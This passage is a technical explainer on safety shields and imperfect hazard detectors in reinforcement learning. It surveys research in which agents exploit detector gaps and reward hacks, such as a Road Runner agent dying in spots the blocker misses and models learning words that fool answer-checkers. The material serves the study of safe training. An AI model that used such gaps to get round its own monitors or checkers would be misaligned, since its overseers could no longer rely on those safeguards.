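2. Write the safety specification as an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run step by step and enters an error state if the run breaks a rule. For the tank, it has to keep track of how recently the valve moved.
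3. Combine the two into a game. On each turn, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, such as a new water level, and the agent sets the valve. The agent loses if the automaton enters the error state. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with the error states and works backward. It adds any state where, for every action of the agent, the environment has some response that leads into the losing set. When there is nothing left to add, the remaining states are the winning region.
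5. In each winning state, allow exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region whatever the environment does next.

The resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 liters. Starting from 93, the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. Similarly, the agent may not close the valve when the level is below 4 liters, because three seconds of outflow could drain 3 liters.

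Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action creates a risk that no later policy can remove. The shield is therefore both sound and complete in the model, but it may still raise false alarms in the real tank. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 liters per second, opening the valve at 94 liters would bring the level to at most 98.5 liters, and the shield would be blocking a safe action.

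An abstraction that allows too little behavior is more dangerous. If the inflow can reach 3 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters could bring the level to 102. In the game, any behavior outside the abstraction is a win for the agent, so the shield doesn't protect against such behavior.

### Shields with a risk threshold

The game treats every possible event as a move by an opponent, however unlikely the event is. For a drone in gusty wind, this may leave no allowed actions at all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use probabilities instead and block only actions that are too risky. The risk of taking action a in state s is

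risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching each. The last factor is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ within the remaining h − 1 steps if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The horizon h is usually finite because, over unlimited time, even a small risk per step becomes close to a certainty.

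Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the risk with a fixed threshold ε. Their shield allows an action if its risk is at most ε, and if no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky ones. Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1, and allow an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The two rules can give quite different results:

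| Risks of the three available actions | Allowed with ε = 5% | Allowed with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 10% | 1%, 2% | 1%, 2% |
| 20%, 30%, 60% | 20% | 20%, 30% |
| 0%, 1%, 4% | 0%, 1%, 4% | 0% |

The relative rule is more permissive when every option is dangerous, and stricter when one option carries no risk at all.

Neither rule limits the total risk of a run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this in their overview with a four-step task. At each step, the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 10%. The total probability of reaching a bad state must stay within 10%. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. It allows B at each later step for the same reason, so an agent that always chooses B reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

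Because B's risk is exactly 10%, the shield is still sound if H contains single actions whose risk exceeds 10%, but not if the hazard is a *policy* whose total risk exceeds 10%. A shield could track the risks already taken, but according to the overview, such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Blocking B everywhere also works in this example, but the same rule could leave the agent with no actions in other environments.

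### What a sound shield guarantees

Suppose a shield with no risk allowance is sound for the true environment, so that it blocks every action that could lead out of the set of safe states. If the agent starts in a safe state and the shield stays on, each action leads to another safe state, so by induction the whole run is safe. This holds for any policy, so an untrained agent that acts at random is as safe as a fully trained one. The agent also cannot discover a missed hazard during training, because the shield misses none.

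Soundness does not guarantee that the agent will perform well. Let Π_F be the set of policies the shield permits and Π_S the set of safe policies. If the shield is sound, Π_F ⊆ Π_S, so the best permitted policy can be no better than the best safe policy. The two earn the same reward only if the shield permits at least one of the best safe policies.

Suppose the warehouse also has three safe routes, worth 9, 8 and 6 points. If the shield wrongly blocks the 6-point route, the robot loses nothing, because it would have chosen the 9-point route anyway. But if the 9-point route is wrongly blocked, the robot can earn at most 8 points, however long it trains. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on whether it blocks an action that the best policy needs, which the false-alarm rate does not measure.

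Oh and colleagues study a perfect filter, which works like a post-posed shield with F = H. They prove that a policy close to the best one in the filtered environment is equally close to the best safe policy when run through the same filter. In their tests with a simulated car, the agent committed no violations when using a filter guaranteed to be safe, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of agents trained without the filter. The theorem does not guarantee how quickly an agent will learn such a policy.

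### Removing the shield after training

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a shield could be used only during training. The test used a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake toward apples of its own color. A player wins by eating all of its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The agent earned 10 points per apple and 100 for a win, and it lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged it to take risks near its opponent.

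The researchers trained agents for 270,000 steps under four conditions. One had no shield. Another had a shield that blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of a collision within the shield's horizon, but gave the agent no feedback. The other two had "informed" shields, one with a 1% risk threshold and one with a 50% threshold, which also gave the agent −100 points for every blocked move. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

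| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Shield (1%), no feedback | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield (1%) | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield (50%) | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and none lost through a collision. Without it, the agent trained behind a silent shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. Negative feedback at the same threshold recovered 78 of those wins. The differences without the shield are too large to be luck over 1,000 games, but the table gives only one figure per condition, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

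These agents use a neural network to estimate how much reward each move will bring, and they choose the move with the highest estimate. The silent shield failed because it blocks dangerous moves without giving feedback, so the network never receives a bad result that would correct an estimate that is too high. It is less clear why feedback did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an unshielded agent may have an easier rule to learn because it is punished at the collision itself, whereas the −100 points punish a move that *could* lead to a collision later.

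*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) nevertheless says that a designer may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This is reasonable if the policy is a table of one allowed action per state, because removing the shield does not change the table. But a neural network that chose the best allowed action during training will choose the best of all actions once the shield is gone, including those the shield blocked. The designer would first have to check that the network chooses no blocked action in any state it can reach, which may be harder than leaving the shield on if the network and environment are large.

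## What does optimization do to the hazards a detector misses?

Behind an unsound detector, an agent can still reach the hazards that the detector misses. The argument that training will make it do so more often has four premises:

1. The detector leaves some hazard unflagged.
2. That hazard earns more reward than safe behavior does.
3. Training can reach it, which means that the agent tries it at least occasionally.
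4. The miss recurs, so whenever the agent behaves the same way, the detector misses it again.

If all four are true, the agent sometimes tries the hazard, earns more than usual, and becomes more likely to try it again. The agent doesn't need to know the detector exists or intend to evade it.

If the detector flags every hazard, a shield built on it keeps every policy safe. If the detector misses a hazard, training still makes that hazard rarer when it yields less reward than the safe alternatives. For example, a robot whose detector misses collisions with walls still learns to avoid them if they delay it and the delay reduces its reward.

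If the agent never tries the hazard, training has nothing to reinforce. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model the training of language models and find that behavior with zero probability at the start stays at zero. Real language models give almost any text some probability, so in practice the outcome depends on whether the hazard turns up in the training samples. In controlled arithmetic tasks that Gupta and Joshi review, the damage depended on the extra reward the missed behavior earned multiplied by how often the model produced it at the start. Training can also bring new hazards within reach. For example, a robot may be unable to drive off the edge of a loading dock until it learns to open the door to the loading bay.

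If the miss doesn't recur, the agent may earn the extra reward on one attempt and get a flag on the next. This discourages the hazard only if flags reduce the agent's reward. Under screening they don't, so the agent still gains from every miss. If each flag carries a large enough penalty, the agent no longer gains from the hazard on average.

### How a small gap grows

Detector B, used as a filter on the thousand plans, lets through all 900 safe plans and 20 hazardous ones. An agent that picks at random from these 920 chooses a hazardous plan 2.2% of the time.

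Suppose a designer now trains this agent to earn more reward. Designers often add KL regularization, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which here is the random choice. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

where π(x) is the probability that the trained policy chooses plan x, and π₀(x) is the probability under the reference policy. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two policies are, and β sets how much that distance costs. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one plan to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) to be the same for every plan, where r(x) is the plan's reward, and therefore

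π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

If all safe plans earn the same and each missed hazard earns b more, the hazardous share of the agent's choices is

20e^(b/β) / (20e^(b/β) + 900).

The ratio b/β measures the optimization pressure toward the missed hazards. The table compares B with no detector and with a better detector that misses one hazard in 100.

| b/β | No detector | Detector B (20 missed) | One hazard missed |
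|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 45% | 14% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 94% | 77% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 96% |

B catches 80% of the hazardous plans in every row, which divides the odds of a hazard by five, but optimization multiplies those odds by e^(b/β). Since e^1.6 is about 5, an increase of 1.6 in b/β cancels that reduction. Even the detector with a 1% miss rate gives little protection once b/β reaches 10.

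A mild test can therefore be misleading. An engineer who trains the agent at b/β = 1 will see hazards in about 6% of its choices and have little reason to expect 77% at b/β = 5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act in, similarly warns that some failures are hard to observe until optimization is strong.

The calculation assumes that training finds the best policy and that no safe plan earns as much as a missed hazard. If 100 of the 900 safe plans also earned the extra b, the hazardous share at b/β = 5 would be 16%, and it could never exceed 20/120, or 17%. Under strong optimization, the danger depends on how the missed hazards compare with the best safe plans, so a designer can also reduce it by making good safe plans available.

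### When the misses are random

Now suppose that the detector makes its errors at random, afresh on each attempt, and that every flag costs the agent a penalty c. Let m be the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate. If safe behavior earns s before penalties, the expected rewards are:

- Safe behavior: s − ac
- Hazardous behavior: s + b − (1 − m)c

Safe behavior pays better if

c(1 − m − a) > b.

For the warehouse robot, the short aisle pays 4 points more than the long route, so b is 4. With detector B's error rates (m = 20%, a = 0), any penalty above 5 points makes the long route better. With detector A's (m = 0, a = 1/3), the penalty has to exceed 6 points. If m and a add up to 1 or more, no penalty makes the long route better, because safe behavior is then flagged at least as often as hazardous behavior.

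B's misses, however, are systematic. It always flags 80 of the hazardous plans and never flags the other 20, so its 20% miss rate does not describe any single plan. For a plan that B never flags, m is 1 and the condition becomes −ac > b, which is impossible. Raising the penalty therefore only drives the agent away from the 80 that B flags. For example, if B imposes a penalty instead of filtering, with b/β = 2 and c/β = 5, the agent almost never chooses the flagged hazards. B itself has not changed, but it misses 97% of the hazards the agent still chooses. As Gupta and Joshi point out, almost all published error rates for answer-checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, so they don't capture this shift in the agent's choices.

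Systematic false alarms have a different effect, because the agent can avoid them. Under A, it can choose one of the 600 safe plans that never raise a flag, so any penalty above b is enough. This difference fits the experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck, 2026), where systematic misses could stall or ruin training but systematic false alarms acted much like random noise.

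### Youden's index and the speed of learning

The quantity 1 − m − a is called Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags hazards and safe cases equally often. If an answer-checker gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for a rejection, right answers average 1 − a points and wrong answers average m, so J is the difference between the two averages. Wrong answers have no other advantage here, so b is 0 and right answers score higher on average whenever J is positive.

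Rad and colleagues work out how quickly a model learns from such a checker. Their training method compares each attempt with the average of a group and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the probability of a wrong answer to a given prompt, then in the simplest version of their model

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation. The last two factors make learning slow when nearly all attempts are right or nearly all are wrong, since a group then offers little to compare. The sign of J determines the direction:

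- If J > 0, wrong answers die out.
- If J = 0, there is no systematic change, only drift.
- If J < 0, wrong answers take over.

Of the two mathematics checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the rule-based one has a J of about 0.90 and the language model acting as judge has a J of about 0.50. For a prompt that the model being trained gets wrong half the time, the equation predicts that it will learn at 90% of the speed a perfect checker would allow with the rule-based checker, and at 51% with the judge. Rad and colleagues summarize this result as "rate, not fate", because both checkers lead to the same end point.

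Random false alarms also slow learning late in training. The error p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the checker passes every right answer, but only as 1/t if it rejects some. Near the end, almost all attempts are right, so without false alarms the rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal. False alarms keep the standard deviation large. In the short experiments by Rad and colleagues, though, misses did slightly more harm than false alarms at the same J.

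KL regularization makes the end point depend on J as well, because training stops where the reward balances the KL penalty. Suppose half the answers are wrong at the start and β is 1/4. The best policy then gets 1.8% of answers wrong with a perfect checker, and 12% with a J of 0.5. So even random checker errors can cause lasting harm when regularization keeps the policy close to its starting point.

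All of this assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of programming tests that accept wrong programs, argues that real checkers instead repeat the same errors on the same tasks. Suppose a checker rejects 99% of the wrong answers a model gives at first but accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase. Its J is high at the start of training. Once the model opens every answer with that phrase, the checker accepts every wrong answer, so m is 1 and J is at most 0. A high J measured before training predicts success only if the errors stay random as the model's behavior changes.

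### Patching the gaps

An engineer who notices the agent choosing a missed hazard can add that hazard to the flagged set. If the engineer does this for 19 of B's 20 missed hazards, the agent will still choose the last one 14% of the time at b/β = 5. In a world with more than 1,000 plans, there may be many hazards that nobody has thought of.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. In the article's main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalize that, the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalize all known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to build a separate machine that administers heroin, to pay people to do it, and to advertise the drug. Each plan differs from the last by roughly what is needed to avoid the newest penalty.

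Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which to expect this:

- The AI searches for whatever leads to its goal. The reason that made the blocked plan attractive then usually applies to similar plans too.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can forbid the center square and check every remaining option, but the real world has no such list.
- The designers cannot state exactly what they value. If they could, they could simply tell the AI to avoid everything of low value.

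In terms of the four premises, the argument explains why a patched detector tends to have another gap, and why the hazard in that gap gives the agent nearly as much reward as the previous one. Yudkowsky also argues that a more capable AI can think of more plans, so patches that work today may fail after an upgrade. He therefore prefers a list of permitted strategies to a list of forbidden ones. A detector based on such a list flags everything that nobody has approved. If the approvals are correct, the detector is sound, but it raises a false alarm on every safe plan missing from the list.

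The argument has little direct evidence. Yudkowsky supports it with an analogy to people who obey the letter of a law but get around its purpose. Comments on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describe a case from the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found that warships could serve as fuel tenders, the supply ships that stay behind the front line. Damaged ships could then swap places with fresh ones. The tournament's directors changed the rule, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

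The LessWrong reply proposes that the AI learn the general rule behind the patches. A cleaning robot given separate rules against breaking white, blue and red vases could infer that it shouldn't break any vase. One commenter objects that this works only when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be the button press itself, and the robot could then learn to get the button pressed by any means. The proposal also replaces hand-written patches with a learned detector, which may have gaps of its own.

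A commenter on Yudkowsky's article agrees that a system maximizing an explicit goal minus some penalties looks doomed, but expects sensible researchers to avoid such designs for many other reasons. Yudkowsky replies that even designs based on human approval will probably end up maximizing something over a rich set of options. So they disagree mainly about what people will build. Training a language model on reward minus a penalty for flags fits the criticized design fairly closely, except that the model may not search through plans the way Yudkowsky describes.

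### Optimizing less

Another response is to leave the gaps in the detector and make the agent optimize less. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A missed hazard is similar, since the agent observes a high reward in a state the designer would score low.

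Everitt and colleagues first prove that no agent can solve the problem without assumptions about where the errors are. Any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the errors can be chosen so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in each. Its average true rewards per step in the two add up to 1, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The house robot, for instance, can't know whether the false reading is the one in the shower or the one it gets for baking a cake. They measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the environment, and show that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

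Assuming that errors are rare does not help an agent that maximizes reward. Suppose that most states are uncorrupted, that many have high rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. With just two corrupt states, an agent that seeks the highest observed reward can still lose a fraction 1 − 1/n of the achievable reward, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 2,000 such states, that is 99.95%. The loss is this large because the agent stays in the state with the highest observed reward, which in the worst case is corrupt. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward can fail just as badly, because it cannot find out which readings are false.

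Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the single best option with a random choice among the good ones. In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least δ. Suppose 2 of 2,000 states are corrupt and δ is 0.968. The theorem assumes that high rewards are common enough for at least 63 states to reach this threshold. At most two of the 63 are corrupt, so the agent picks an honest state with a probability of about 0.968 or more. It then earns at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, and loses at most 6%. In general, with q corrupt states among N and the best choice of δ, the average regret per step is at most

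1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

For detector B, with 20 missed hazards among 920 plans, the bound is 27%, provided that the plans meet the theorem's assumptions.

Random choice alone isn't enough to avoid corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. A policy that only makes better-looking actions more likely ends up in the corrupt state almost every time, because so many actions lead there. A quantilizer chooses between the two states rather than among the actions, and picks each state half the time. In small simulations, quantilizers earned more true reward than standard learners, though their results varied a lot from run to run.

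These guarantees depend on good options far outnumbering corrupt ones. They also assume that an agent can stay in one state and collect reward, which most tasks don't allow. Everitt and colleagues prove a bound for the general case, but it can be much weaker, and they call the algorithm behind it unsuitable for practical use. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. The amount of reward a quantilizer gives up also varies. In a boat-racing game where an agent scored points by circling instead of finishing, circling earned only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer would have given up little. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) nevertheless expects quantilization to reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it restricts everything an agent does, including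 its harmless plans.

Everitt and colleagues also offer a way to find the gaps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check a false reading. If it can also learn about the state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower, it can compare the answers. When at most q states give false reports, a majority vote among more than 2q independent reports about a state gives its true reward. With two corrupt states, five reports are enough. This works for errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the report, but fails if every observer has the same blind spot.

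### When a few errors are enormous

KL regularization also limits optimization. In the example with detector B, a large β keeps the hazardous share small, but every missed hazard in that example has the same extra reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when a few errors are enormous. They write the observed reward as V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

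Suppose an agent behaves as before, except that with probability 10/t it produces an outcome whose error exceeds a large number t. This adds about 10 points to its average reward, whatever t is. The next table shows how far this change moves the policy from its starting point. Errors above t originally had probability e^(−t) in the light-tailed case and e^(−√t) in the heavy-tailed case.

| t | New probability of an error above t | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail |
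|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.01 |

Gaining the 10 points always takes about 10 units of divergence when the tail is light. With a heavy tail, the divergence needed approaches zero as t grows, so the KL penalty no longer limits the agent. The formula for the best policy also fails, because the weights exp(r/β) add up to infinity.

On 99,999 of every 100,000 attempts, the agent in the last row behaves as it did before training, and nearly all its extra reward comes from the one exception. Kwa and colleagues call such an outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" if the observed reward grows without limit while the true value stays no better than at the start. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If the exception is a dangerous action, a small KL divergence is no evidence that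 the agent is safe.

Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that such policies exist, and that training may find others. The problem also can't arise when the reward is bounded, as it is with a pass-or-fail checker, although the checker's misses can still spread as B's did. When they examined two open reward models, which score the responses of language models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings of text also found little. An agent that used the best string 1% of the time would move about 13 units from its starting policy and gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and future reward models may behave differently.

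A designer can also measure distance differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which charges more for making a very rare outcome common. One version of it is

log Σ π(x)²/π₀(x).

In the heavy-tailed example, this penalty is about 22 at t = 1,000 and 977 at t = 1,000,000, so the trick is penalized more heavily as the errors get rarer. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the observed reward finite for a family of heavy tails that includes this one. However, the limit doesn't ensure that the reward matches what the designer wants.

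Light tails do not ensure that either. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, but only if V has no upper bound and the errors are independent of it. They doubt that independence is realistic, and they show that errors averaging zero at every level of quality are not enough. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The checker scores answers without error when their quality is below −1 or above 1, but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the mediocre ones in between. Selecting answers that score above 6 then yields more than a million overrated mediocre answers for every excellent one.

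A commenter on the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, concludes that without independence almost any outcome is possible, including a harmless one. That is true of errors in general, but a detector's systematic misses are a more specific case, because the error is the penalty the agent should have received and occurs only on hazards.

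## What happened when agents were trained against detectors with gaps?

In an early experiment with a learned detector, *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted an agent to learn each of three Atari games without causing a single catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a beginner agent play at reduced speed. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, and this "blocker" acted as a shield for the rest of training. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, which meant more false alarms.

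Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as one. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A player can avoid each one at the last moment, so the person overseeing the agent did not need to be good at the game.

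Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers paired it with agents it had never overseen, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Results were worse in Road Runner because an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment on the first level. It then repeats part of that level, where it scores more than it would on the second. With an early version of the blocker, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a way of dying in a part of the screen that looked unlike the blocker's training images. The death rate had spiked a few times before, but the agent's reward fell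 during those spikes, so it was not yet benefiting from the deaths. The late rise meets all four conditions in the argument about missed hazards: the blocker had a gap, exploiting it increased the reward, the agent stumbled on it, and the blocker missed it repeatedly.

The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000, but the goal had been zero. An agent with no oversight averaged one death per 200 frames.

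### Blocking compared with penalties

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but not prevented from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was too large for any reward in the episode to offset. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to approach zero in any of the three games, and they scored lower than the agents with a blocker.

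In Pong, the cause was forgetting. The researchers counted how often a trained agent tried to enter the forbidden zone while the blocker was there to stop it. They varied whether the agent was still learning, and whether it chose its actions with some randomness or always took its most probable action.

| Attempts per 100 episodes | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness | 1.2 | 0.3 |
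| Always the likeliest action | 7.9 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, so chance alone cannot explain the attempts. An agent that has learned to avoid the zone stops receiving penalties for it, and further training can then overwrite what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. Under a penalty, the agent has to cause another catastrophe to relearn to avoid the zone. A blocker lets it relearn without causing harm, which is a second reason, after the one from the Snake experiments, to leave the blocker on after training.

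The blocker's main cost was human labor. The time a person needs to label the training data is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the blocker has to learn from. For Pong, this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds,

or a little over four hours. The middle number was small because a beginner in Pong enters the forbidden zone all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the character can fall off ledges in many different rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all, and the researchers estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year. The labor therefore grows as catastrophes become rarer, so a careful agent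 is more expensive to build a detector for than a reckless one.

### Answer-checkers that make random errors

More recent experiments mostly train language models. When the detector is an answer-checker, a missed hazard is a wrong answer that earns a reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, the model made a group of attempts at each problem, and the researchers swapped passes and failures for the whole group with probability p, choosing at random again each time a problem came up. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate were therefore both p, and Youden's index was 1 − 2p.

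With accurate tests, the model Qwen3 8B reached an average score of 0.890 on problems it had not trained on, where 1 means passing every test. The table gives the loss in points, each worth a hundredth of the full score.

| Groups with reversed results | Loss late in training |
|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | less than 1 point |
| 25% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 2.0 points |
| 40% or more | large |

These figures come from three to six runs per setting, and the 95% interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points. The pattern still fits the theory that random errors slow learning without changing its direction. Reversing a group's results flips the sign of each attempt's advantage, which is its score relative to the group's average. If a fraction p of groups is reversed, the training signal shrinks on average to 1 − 2p of its normal size, or 60% when p is 20%. It points the right way until p reaches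 50%.

The way random errors were distributed also affected the score. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the test results for 10% of individual attempts instead of 10% of whole groups, the final score was 0.863 instead of 0.883. Replacing the tests with a language model judge that predicted their results could lower the score much more. The best score during training was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge was used in only one run, and the two judges differed in how many errors they made as well as in which ones. The researchers state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

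### Checkers that accept the same wrong answers

Egashira and colleagues built such blind spots into a checker for arithmetic. They first used an accurate checker to train two language models to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers, and both models went from about 20% of answers right to about 90%. They then repeated the training with checkers that each had one known error.

| The checker's error | Effect on training |
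|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones at random | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | Falls to almost no right answers |

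When the checker accepted near misses, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers. Almost all attempts then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

The two words had different effects because the model answered differently when it used them. With the polite word, it added a courteous opening and then mostly did the sum correctly, but with the programming word, it started to write something that looked like a program and made up the result. Egashira and colleagues measured this by taking the answers that contained a given phrase and using an accurate checker to calculate how much better or worse than average they were. When a phrase was common at the start, training tended to collapse if the answers containing it were worse than average and to level off if they were better. Rare phrases that appeared in worse answers usually disappeared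 before they could do harm.

The starting miss rate did not predict these results. One comparison used two checkers that accepted wrong answers within a fixed distance of the right one. The first accepted errors on both sides, and the second on one side only. The one-sided checker accepted a strictly smaller range of wrong answers, so it missed fewer at the start, but training with it ended worse, especially for one of the models. This is probably because it pushed the model steadily toward answers that were too high, or too low, while the two-sided checker favored neither direction.

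False alarms were far less harmful, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every correct answer in English, and at first almost all the correct answers were in English. Of the two models trained with it, one learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to make the checker misjudge the language of its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

An accurate checker could repair much of the damage, even when used sparingly. Where training had leveled off, using it at every tenth step was mostly enough, but preventing the collapse took an accurate check at every second step. In most cases the models kept the trick and learned to combine it with correct answers, which satisfied both checkers.

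### A leaky test suite that did little harm

The errors in that experiment were artificial, and the researchers chose some of them because they were easy to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines the errors in a test suite that people actually use, the original tests of MBPP. These have about three tests per problem and accept some wrong programs every time. Its researchers trained one group of models on the original tests and another on about 105 additional tests per problem, with the same 250 problems and computing budget and five runs each. They fixed their main criteria before the results were in.

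After 400 training steps, the models trained on the additional tests were ahead by 0.20 percentage points on new problems, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The largest difference that would count as harmless had been set at 1.5 points. The share of rewards that went to programs failing the additional tests hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. These figures are for the main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The share stayed flat in one of two other small models and declined in the other. A further experiment trained those two models for 800 steps and also found no growth, although it would probably have missed a four-point rise in one of them.

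An audit of all 2,821 programs from the main model that were rewarded but failed the additional tests found that 48% were truly wrong, so the gaps were real. The other failures were mainly due to faults in the additional tests or in how the programs were run. A check before training helped predict where the gaps were. On problems where it had found leaks, 46% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2% on the other problems.

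The detector in this training systematically missed some errors the model could make, but the misses did not spread, because undetected wrong programs earned no more reward than correct ones. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two are right and one is wrong in a way the tests miss. All three earn the same reward, so training strengthens them equally. The wrong programs were also ordinary mistakes that the models had been making before training. On the problem where the most wrong programs passed the tests, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different, and a search for deliberate cheating found none. A flaw in one problem's tests is no use on the next problem, so the models had no general trick to learn.

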